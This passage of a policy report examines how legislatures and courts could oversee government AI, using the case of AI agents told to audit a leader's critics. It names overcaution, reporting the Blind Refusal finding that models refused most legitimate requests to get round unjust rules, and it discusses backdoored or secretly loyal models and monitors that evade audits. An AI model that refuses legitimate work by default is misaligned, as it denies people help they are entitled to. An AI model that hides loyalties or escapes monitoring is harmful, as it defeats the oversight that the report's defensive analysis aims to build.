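| 23 November | The minister for government services gives parliament almost 100 pages of emails and texts |

OpenAI told the government 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that this was "not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. "Fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints, could not work here because only the company responsible knew about the breach.

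The committee obtained an apology, an explanation and a promise of faster notice. Kwon said OpenAI had since told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). A parliament has little power over a witness who lives abroad. The committee also had to rely on OpenAI's own review for the claim that there were no further Australian incidents.

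The government's nine-day delay became public when the minister released the documents after Senator Fatima Payman requested them. The government is now considering requiring companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome this. A reporting duty would stop a company from waiting a month while it gathered facts, but it would not help with a breach that the company failed to notice.

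### Control of money

Congress decides what agencies may spend, but the new majority will find some of the money already committed. A 2025 law funded ICE through the rest of Trump's term, and Scripps News expects him to veto any attempt to take the money back. Agencies also appear to be withholding science funds that Congress told them to spend. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House science committee, wants laws to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

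AI could make it harder for a legislature to limit an agency's work by cutting its budget. Suppose an agency spends $100 million on 1,000 investigators. Halving that budget would stop about half of their work. If software could do the same work for $5 million, the agency might find the money elsewhere in its budget. A large change in how an agency works may also barely show in its accounts. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered federal agencies ChatGPT for $1 each for a year.

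Conditions on spending therefore matter more than amounts. A clause that forbids an agency from spending money on AI that refuses asylum claims without an officer's approval would apply whatever the software cost. Congress could put it in one of the annual spending bills, which a president is reluctant to veto because parts of the government would have to close. Someone would still have to check that the agency complied.

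### Auditors

In the US federal government, auditing and investigating agencies is largely the job of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the inspectors general. The inspectors general work inside departments, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. GAO works for Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them.

AI could let auditors examine far more cases. Suppose an agency has wrongly refused 50 of 100,000 applicants. An auditor who reads 200 files at random has about a 10% chance of seeing any of those refusals. Software that read every file and recognised half of the errors would find 25. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the correct decisions, staff would have to read about 1,000 more files, which is still far less work than reading all 100,000.

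Secrecy is harder for legislatures to overcome than the volume of documents. Software cannot search files that an agency refuses to hand over, and intelligence agencies have long limited what GAO can see.

### Technology assessment offices

Congress once had its own office to advise it on new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 under a board with equal numbers from each party and each chamber. In 1988 the office warned of a significant probability that the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war, but Congress continued to fund the programme.

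In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's costs, closed the Office of Technology Assessment, saving about $22 million a year. Critics had complained that its studies took too long and repeated work done elsewhere, and some conservatives thought it was biased. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2018 the House rejected a proposal to spend $2.5 million on reopening it by 217 votes to 195. A House committee approved $6 million the following year, but the final budget left it out. The Government Accountability Office enlarged its own science and technology team in 2019, which weakens the case for a separate office, though an office overseen by a board of members of Congress could more easily advise on decisions Congress had not yet made.

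Several European parliaments kept similar offices. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short briefings for both houses. In France, 18 deputies and 18 senators carry out the studies themselves, so some of the people who vote on a law have studied the subject. The German Bundestag pays an outside research institute to run its office. These offices mainly advise. They can help a committee decide which records to request from a ministry, but the committee still has to obtain them.

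### How legislatures use AI themselves

Legislators have also begun to use AI for their own work. In September 2025 the House announced that it would give Microsoft's Copilot to as many as 6,000 staff. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has used a system called Ulysses since 2018 to sort bills and citizens' comments. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, also in Brazil, passed a law on stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it told his colleagues only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it.

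These examples show that legislatures use AI, but not that it helps them with oversight. The closest evidence comes from trials with officials, such as the one at the Central Bank of Ireland, where staff who used AI were worse at gathering information from a whole document. Investigators need that skill to connect an email on page 40 with a contract on page 9,000. The tools available in late 2026 may do much better, and a committee could check by giving the same old set of subpoenaed documents to two teams, one with AI and one without.

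AI also makes it harder for legislators to tell what the public wants. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators answered the AI's emails less often than the students', but the gap was less than two percentage points. A company or agency could use the same method to send so many emails that legislators overlook real complaints.

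Finally, a legislature that buys commercial AI may depend on a company it is investigating. Copilot, for example, has relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

### A single committee for AI

The new Congress has to decide who will lead its work on AI, which is now split among many committees, including those for science, commerce, intelligence and homeland security. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee, a temporary panel for one subject. Semafor has since reported that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction (Lau and colleagues). In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers but lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said what he thinks, and on 4 December it was still unclear whether the Senate would get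 a new committee, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

A single AI committee could hire and keep a few good specialists, so that committees wouldn't have to compete for them. But it would also let lobbyists focus their efforts on one committee. A select committee might have to rely on other committees to turn its findings into bills, unless the House gave it the power to write them. A select committee that only investigated would be the easier compromise, because existing chairs would lose less authority.

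Members of Congress launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November, with three co-chairs and 26 other members. The caucus promises to bring in developers and experts to brief members after serious incidents, and to support bipartisan bills, according to Representative George Whitesides's press release, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). A caucus is a voluntary group that cannot issue subpoenas or amend legislation. But eight of the 29 members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulation.

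### Changing the law

A statute can make permanent what a committee would otherwise have to fight for each time, such as regular reports or access to records. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow or shut down certain systems. They would also have to report incidents and preserve the technical records, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

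Most of the proposals on advanced models and cybersecurity that Crowell & Moring lists are about companies, not the government's own use of AI. Some would give the executive more power. Lieu's bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers over models. A Congress worried about both AI companies and the president could therefore strengthen the president by trying to regulate the companies.

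In Britain, by contrast, the government usually controls the majority in parliament and can pass a law when it chooses. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A government update a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier AI. By convention ministers reply to such a report within two months, but they do not have to accept its recommendations. The committee can argue for a law but is unlikely to get one through parliament against the government's wishes.

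### Expertise and political will

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, blames a lack of expertise, saying in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He is right about the technical details, but legislatures regulate medicines and aircraft without being able to make them. That same week, ten members from both parties, including several specialists in AI policy, asked the House to take up legislation immediately. Johnson instead cancelled a day of votes and sent members home early for the election recess, FedScoop reports in *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

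The record on documents also suggests that a lack of political will is the bigger problem. Blumenthal could not get records while his party was in the minority. Yet on 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the Commerce Department's licensing records for chip exports to China. Chairs from the president's own party can evidently get information from the executive when they want to. Blumenthal's deadline offers a test. If the records arrive after 3 January, his lack of a majority was the obstacle, and if his staff then cannot make sense of them, they also lack expertise.

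Campaign money may make both parties less willing to act. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* cites campaign records showing that members of the House Democrats' AI commission had received unusually large support from the industry. This does not prove that the money changed anyone's position, and Lieu, who sits on that commission, still proposed the kill switch.

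Party loyalty is a more general problem. Democrats have good reason to investigate a Republican president's surveillance software, but they may lose interest if a Democrat inherits it. The Australian committee had an easier task because its chair, a member of the governing Labor Party, was questioning a foreign company rather than the government. Payman, who had left Labor in 2024, made the request that led to the release of documents about the government's own delay.

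Some legislatures give the minority its own powers. Germany's constitution requires the Bundestag to open an inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. In the United States, a 1928 law lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from the executive, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether they can sue to enforce a request.

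## Proposed institutions and rules for keeping government AI accountable

Hearings and subpoenas usually come after something has gone wrong, and in the United States they depend on which party controls Congress. Reformers have proposed safeguards that could work earlier or without a congressional majority. Some would set rules for when a government may deploy AI, and others would let outsiders see what the systems are doing. The most ambitious would change the AI itself, or who supplies it, so that a leader could not easily use it to break the law.

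### An example: tax audits of critics

An example makes the differences between these proposals easier to see. Suppose a tax agency uses AI agents to choose which taxpayers to audit, request their documents and open the cases. The agents open 400,000 audits a year among 100 million taxpayers. The head of government wants them to audit 200 critics. The leader could send a list of names, as the Nixon White House did when it gave one to IRS Commissioner Johnnie Walters, or order a rule that looks neutral, such as auditing everyone paid by three foundations that support investigative journalism.

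In the United States, a president who sent a tax official a list of taxpayers to audit would probably be breaking the law. A 1998 statute forbids the president, the vice president and their staff from asking "any officer or employee" of the tax agency to audit a particular taxpayer. An employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. But an AI agent is neither an officer nor an employee, so a government lawyer could argue that the ban does not cover instructions given to one, although the statute also forbids indirect requests. The agent would also have no legal duty to report the instruction.

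### Rules on deployment

Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require its own authorisation before the executive deploys high-capability AI. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a more detailed version, in which Congress would approve individual systems for particular functions. Either rule would address the danger that agencies hand more and more work to AI without a vote. For example, the legislature could let AI agents check arithmetic but leave officials to decide whom to audit. A leader would then need those officials to cooperate in choosing whom to audit, and one of them might refuse.

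San Francisco has tried something similar on a small scale. Since 2019, city departments have needed the elected board's approval to acquire or use surveillance technology. But in 2024 voters let the police use new surveillance tools for up to a year before sending the board a policy on their use.

Rozenshtein's main objection to his own proposal is that a president can veto it, or interpret it narrowly once it is law. Congress could reduce the risk of a veto by attaching the rule to a spending bill. A law that named a function, such as choosing people for audit, would be harder to interpret narrowly than one that covered "high-capability" models, because officials could dispute which models qualify. In a parliamentary system, a government with a loyal majority could authorise its own use of AI.

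He also suggests that emergency declarations should expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. In France, a state of emergency already lapses after 12 days unless parliament extends it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, parliament extended the emergency six times, until November 2017, and wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. An expiry date means legislators must vote to continue an emergency, but they may keep approving extensions if they are frightened.

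Emergency limits would not affect the tax audits, because the leader can order them without an emergency. An expiry date on the agents' authorisation would be more relevant. If it lapsed after each election, a new leader would need the legislature's approval to keep using the system. But new leaders often have their largest majorities just after an election, so the legislature might vote when it was least willing to refuse.

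Canada has the best-known working example of an impact assessment. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, federal departments must complete a questionnaire about a system before using it, with questions about, for example, who is affected and whether mistakes can be reversed. The score places the system in one of four levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. A person must make the final decision at the top two levels, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must also approve any system at the highest level. Departments must publish the results of the assessment.

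Filling in the form can guard against carelessness, because a department that has to explain how people can challenge a decision may notice that they can't. The usual objection is that the department answering the questions already wants the system. Publishing the answers lets outsiders dispute them, but they may be incomplete. In the United States, Brookings found that most deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

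An impact assessment would do little about the tax audits. The agency might have completed it honestly years earlier, under another government, and sending the agents a list of names would not change any of its answers.

Canada requires a person to decide the most serious cases, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants an official to formally approve high-stakes outcomes. Experiments with caseworkers and health workers show that reviewers miss many errors. Caputo proposes checks on the reviewers. An agency could investigate officials who approve cases faster than anyone could read them, or who never overrule the system, and require written reasons for the most serious decisions.

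These checks would catch an inattentive reviewer, but even a careful one could miss the abuse in the tax audits. If the agency divided the 200 files among 40 reviewers, each would see five among thousands of others, and every file might contain something worth auditing. The reviewers would notice nothing unless they compared names. A person who had to approve the agents' instructions would see the whole list and could refuse, as Walters did. Human review of the instructions therefore offers more protection against abuse than human review of individual decisions.

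### An inspector general for AI

Rozenshtein proposes an independent inspector general for AI, with technical experts and clearance to examine classified systems. This would address two weaknesses of existing oversight: investigators may not understand the software, and secrecy may keep them from examining it.

In a relevant precedent, the US tax agency's inspector general reported in 2013 that officials had singled out groups applying for tax-exempt status for extra scrutiny because of names such as "Tea Party", which conservative groups used. The officials said nobody outside the agency had influenced them, and a later report found that they had also used left-wing terms. The inspector general exposed a selection rule that the agency's managers had failed to stop, but only three years after it began and after members of Congress had raised complaints.

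An inspector looking for the 200 critics would need to do more than sample files. A random sample of 500 audits would have only a 22% chance of including a critic, and the critic's file would probably look ordinary. Reading the agents' instructions would reveal the list much faster. The rule about the three foundations would take more work, because the inspector would have to ask why anyone had chosen those three.

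The main objection is that the president can dismiss inspectors general. Rozenshtein also worries that inspectors might come to share the interests of the agencies they oversee. Congress could place the new inspector in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot remove. The inspector would then be more independent, but might have more difficulty getting access to classified systems.

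### A fuller record of each system

Courts usually review an agency's decision by reading the file behind it. If a language model contributed, the file may contain a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its answer. Caputo's "Model and System Dossier" would add a record of the system itself. It would cover:

- what the system does, and how much officials really use their power to overrule it
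- what data it learned from, how accurate it is and whether it works worse for some groups
- how testers tried to make it fail, and how the agency monitors it now
- what has changed since it was introduced, who approved the changes and who is responsible
- what the supplier's contract lets auditors see

A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need a long dossier, while one that sorts the post would need very little documentation. If an update significantly changed the results, the reasons for them or the people affected, the agency would have to announce it and explain its expected effect.

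Caputo also proposes "deference to audit", which would give agencies a reason to cooperate. If an agency had tested its system properly and obtained independent verification, a court would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests had missed. Several bodies would share the auditing, including the Government Accountability Office, the inspectors general and units inside the agencies. A central office might review the riskiest systems. Caputo suggests the president's budget office as one possible location, but it would be a poor judge of a system that the president was misusing.

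One objection to Caputo's proposal is that it adds paperwork to a government that already has too much. He replies that agencies can reuse one evaluation across thousands of decisions, so the effort spent on oversight should grow more slowly than the amount of work overseen. He accepts that his proposal fails if that effort grows just as fast. Nobody has tried the proposal, so there is no evidence of how fast the effort would grow.

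The dossier would be better at exposing a changed rule than at exposing a list of names. If the agency audited far more charities, its figures would show the change. But auditing 200 extra people from a list would raise the total by only 0.05%, well below any sensible threshold for announcing a change. The change log might also omit the list, because a list is an instruction to the model, not an update to it. The record would therefore need to include instructions as well as software. American courts also generally review the final tax bill, not the decision to open an audit, so a critic could spend a year answering questions before a judge saw the dossier.

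### A registry of agents and automatic reports

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that would link every AI agent to an identified legal person. Software would check each action against the agent's legal instructions in real time, and revoking the agent's permissions would end its authority to act. The proposal is meant to make clear who is responsible when an agent causes harm. The registry would also help show which online agents work for the government.

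Because a legal person can be an organisation, a registry might name only the tax agency as responsible for auditing the critics. A government registry would need to name an individual officer. That officer would then have a personal reason to question the list of people to audit, since a later government might prosecute the officer. But the leader could choose a loyal officer or use unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system among its limits, and testing in practice among their open questions.

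O'Keefe and colleagues also propose automatic reports to legislative committees, which would not depend on the officer's courage. Suppose the agents reported any instruction or case that looked politically motivated. If they flagged half of the 200 improper audits and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other 400,000, a committee would receive 500 reports, 100 of them genuine, which is few enough for its staff to investigate. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a less ambitious version too, in which a separate AI system would audit the government's AI without revealing sensitive information. It could report to the committee that someone had submitted a list of 200 names without disclosing anyone's tax return.

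The executive would object that automatic reporting exposes confidential work, and limiting what the reports contain would only partly meet this objection. The greater difficulty is political, because a committee controlled by the leader's party might not read the reports. They would therefore have to go to members of both parties. The executive would also run the reporting software, and could switch it off or redefine what counts as suspicious unless someone outside the executive could check.

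### How clear criteria can help a later government

Most of these proposals assume that clearer rules and records make abuse harder. Peterson warns that a later government acting in bad faith could also learn from them what it can get approved. For example, Caputo wants agencies to set in advance the threshold for announcing a change. That is fair to the agencies, but a leader would also know how many extra audits could go unannounced.

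The rule about the three foundations is the kind of abuse Peterson has in mind. Each time an automated legal review rejected a draft, officials could add a few other charities and submit it again. If each version had a 10% chance of passing, the leader would have a 41% chance of getting one through in five attempts, and more than 99% in 50.

Peterson proposes three safeguards in response. The first limits how many versions a leader can submit in a given period. The second separates the people and systems that review proposals from those that carry them out, and restricts who sees the detailed feedback. The third is a quick remedy for abuse that gets through, such as a tribunal that could suspend the audits within days. He argues that these measures would reduce what insiders can learn while preserving the records that overseers need.

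Honest officials also need to know why a review rejected their proposal, and a limit of five attempts could delay a lawful reform. A government might therefore reserve the strictest limits for powers that a leader could use against opponents, such as tax audits, broadcasting licences and criminal investigations, and exempt routine matters like parking permits.

### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

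All the safeguards so far rely on people outside the software. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve the people they work for only within the law, and should themselves refuse orders to break it. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

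One proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and require developers to design agents that obey them. A more familiar approach is to make users and developers pay for the harm their agents cause, but the proposers consider this weak against governments because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from being sued. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical assessment of the proposal, points out that it builds on existing law about people who act for others, which assumes that these people have their own duty to obey the law and remain accountable when they break it.

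Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would translate a few laws into code. Language models can, with some reliability, read the laws themselves, search for court rulings and reason about how they apply. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that today's agents are brittle, and aim their proposal mainly at future systems as capable as human experts. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that before a government gives agents power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when told not to.

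The idea is still at the research stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars in August 2025 and does not claim that they agreed.

If it worked, a law-following agent would be the only proposed safeguard that stopped the list of critics without a person having to notice it. Every copy of the agent would apply the 1998 statute and refuse. The neutral-looking rule would be harder to stop, because each audit could be lawful on its own and the agent would have to infer the motive. A determined leader could also replace the agent with a more obedient one. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic may make suppliers reluctant to offer a law-following agent.

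### When the government's own lawyers approve

A law-following AI agent needs a way to decide what the law is. *Law-Following AI* suggests that agents might consult lawyers in hard cases, but the lawyers most readily available to a government's AI agent work for the government. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives opinions that the rest of the executive branch normally treats as binding. In August 2002, the office defined torture very narrowly in a memo that supported the CIA's harsh interrogation of prisoners. Jack Goldsmith withdrew the memo in 2004, when he ran the office.

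Suppose the office now advises that the 1998 statute does not cover instructions to software. If the agents accept that opinion, the audits go ahead, and the leader has in effect given the agents legal permission. Human officials might accept the opinion too, but some could still resign or talk to a journalist.

If the agents instead rely on their own interpretation of the statute, the company that trained them gains influence over what an elected government may do. Two companies' models could also interpret the same sentence differently, so how the law is applied would depend on which model the agency had bought.

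Courts are the most legitimate judges of a disputed law, but they are slow and can act only when someone brings a case. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could be built to comply automatically with court orders. That would settle the matter once a judge had ruled, even if the government's lawyers disagreed, but it would not help the critics before then.

A compromise would be for AI agents to refuse orders that a statute or court ruling plainly forbids, and to carry out most disputed orders while recording the legal opinion they relied on. For a short list of dangerous actions, such as investigating named opponents or using force inside the country, the agent would wait for an independent body to approve the order, even if the executive's own lawyers considered it lawful. The government could fairly complain that this delays lawful decisions. But if the legislature wrote the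 list, elected representatives would be responsible for the delay, rather than a software company. The independent body would also have to answer quickly, because some of these decisions could be urgent.

### Whether current models refuse

A direct test would put an AI agent in a simulated tax agency, give it the list on the apparent authority of the agency's head, and record whether it opened the audits. Few or no such tests seem to have been published. The closest evidence is from *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which gave 24 American and Chinese models requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's.

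On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests in which the user would take power from someone. They refused 14.5% when someone would lose power without the user gaining it, and 3.1% when the user would gain power at nobody's expense. When the user would take power from others, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% if the target was an individual to 41.3% if it was a whole society. A leader who targeted critics one at a time would therefore be making the kind of request that models seldom refuse.

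Models were also more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be an AI agent, and for power grabs the odds of refusal roughly doubled. This could matter in an automated agency, where orders may arrive through other software. But Martorell and colleagues tested only single requests for advice, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. The requests did not specify any illegal method, so helping was not necessarily wrong. The results show that models refuse some kinds of power-seeking requests more often than others, but they do not measure how often models would obey an unlawful order.

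*Blind Refusal* (2026) found that, across 18 model configurations, models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, but declined to help regardless. These refusals could favour whoever writes the rules. If the leader officially ordered the audits, a tax officer who asked such a model how to avoid carrying them out might get no help.

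### Developers' rules on concentrating power

Martorell and colleagues note that AI developers have already published some rules of their own. Anthropic's models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's should not erode participation in civic life. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, even if Anthropic itself asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts and elections can still check the power, and whether the action depends on secrecy.

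The secret list of critics would fail all three tests, while the rule about foundations might pass. These documents state how the companies intend their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. The companies can also rewrite the documents without a public vote. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-purpose models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a legislature could not assume that a version built for the government follows the same rules. A contract or statute could require the developer to disclose any differences.

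### Audits for hidden loyalties

A model might follow the law in every test and still secretly serve someone. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how Congress and the public could be confident that a government system has no "backdoors" that would make it break the law under certain conditions. In the example, a hidden loyalty could cause the agents to audit critics even if no one had given an order that an inspector could find.

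Audits for hidden objectives in AI models have had mixed results. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded using access to the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors without access to a model's internal workings could miss a loyalty to a specific person or group that appeared only in narrow circumstances.

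Suppliers may object that fuller access would expose their trade secrets. For court cases, Caputo proposes confidential disclosure to the judge and the challengers' experts, and a government could put similar audit rights in its contracts. Even a perfect audit for hidden loyalties would not stop the leader's list, because an agent that openly obeys the head of government has no hidden loyalty to detect.

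### Several independent suppliers

Buying AI models from several suppliers limits the damage that a hidden loyalty or bad update in one model could do, and makes it easier to drop a supplier. The US Defense Department already uses several.

Using models from several suppliers can protect the critics if every model must approve an audit, but it makes an improper audit easier to carry out if one approval is enough. Suppose each of three models independently refuses an improper audit 13.8% of the time, the average refusal rate that Martorell and colleagues found for power grabs against individuals. If all three must approve, there is a 36% chance that at least one refuses. If the leader needs only one to approve, the chance that all three refuse is about 0.3%.

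Real models would not decide independently, because they learn from similar data and companies copy one another's methods. But in the *PowerBench* tests, which also included requests unrelated to power, their average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%. A leader free to choose would pick a model near the bottom of that range, so someone else should choose the models, and the rule should require agreement between them for sensitive decisions. Requiring agreement would add cost and delay, which would be hard to justify for 400,000 routine audits but reasonable for any instruction that names individuals.

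Caputo also suggests that governments might develop their own AI for core functions. This would end their dependence on companies but also remove an outside supplier that might refuse a government's demands, so a publicly owned model would need an owner beyond the leader's control.

### Comparable AI for courts and legislatures

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts and Congress may need help to adopt AI faster, so that the executive does not get too far ahead. Rozenshtein also proposes technical training for judges and access to independent experts. Better tools would be particularly useful for detecting the disguised order. If the tax agency normally audits 0.4% of taxpayers, fewer than one of the 200 critics should face an audit in a typical year. A court or committee that searched the records and found that all 200 had been audited would have strong evidence of abuse, even if the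 rule looked neutral.

A court or legislative committee could use AI tools to detect an order to audit the government's critics. It would need the audit records and a list of critics, which it could compile from public statements. The tools would expose the order only after the audits had begun, and only if the court or committee had a right to see the data. Courts and legislatures should also buy their tools separately from the executive, so that it cannot restrict or monitor them.

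### How far each proposal has got

The table describes the position in late 2026. "Tried" includes research experiments and partial versions.

| Proposal | Status | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative authorisation for high-capability AI | Only proposed nationally | San Francisco has tried a local version for surveillance technology |
| Short expiry dates on emergency powers | In force in some countries | France has a 12-day limit; Rozenshtein's 30 or 60 days is only a proposal for the US |
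| Impact assessments | In force | Canada, and US agencies for high-impact uses |
| Mandatory human review | In force | Canada, for the two highest impact levels |
| Inspector general for AI | Only proposed | General inspectors exist, but the US president can dismiss them |
| Model and System Dossier | Only proposed | US inventory and testing rules cover some of the same information |
| Registry linking agents to responsible officers | Only proposed | Blycha and colleagues have described a design |
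| Automatic reports to committees | Only proposed | O'Keefe and colleagues raise it as a research question |
| Limits on repeated submissions, with separate review | Only proposed | Peterson derives them from a formal model |
| Law-following AI | Only proposed as a legal duty | Some developers have voluntary rules; tests cover related behaviour |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Tried | Research experiments, with mixed results |
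| Several independent suppliers | Tried | The US Defense Department uses several, but not as a check on unlawful orders |
| Comparable AI for courts and legislatures | Tried in part | The US House and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies use AI, mostly for routine work |
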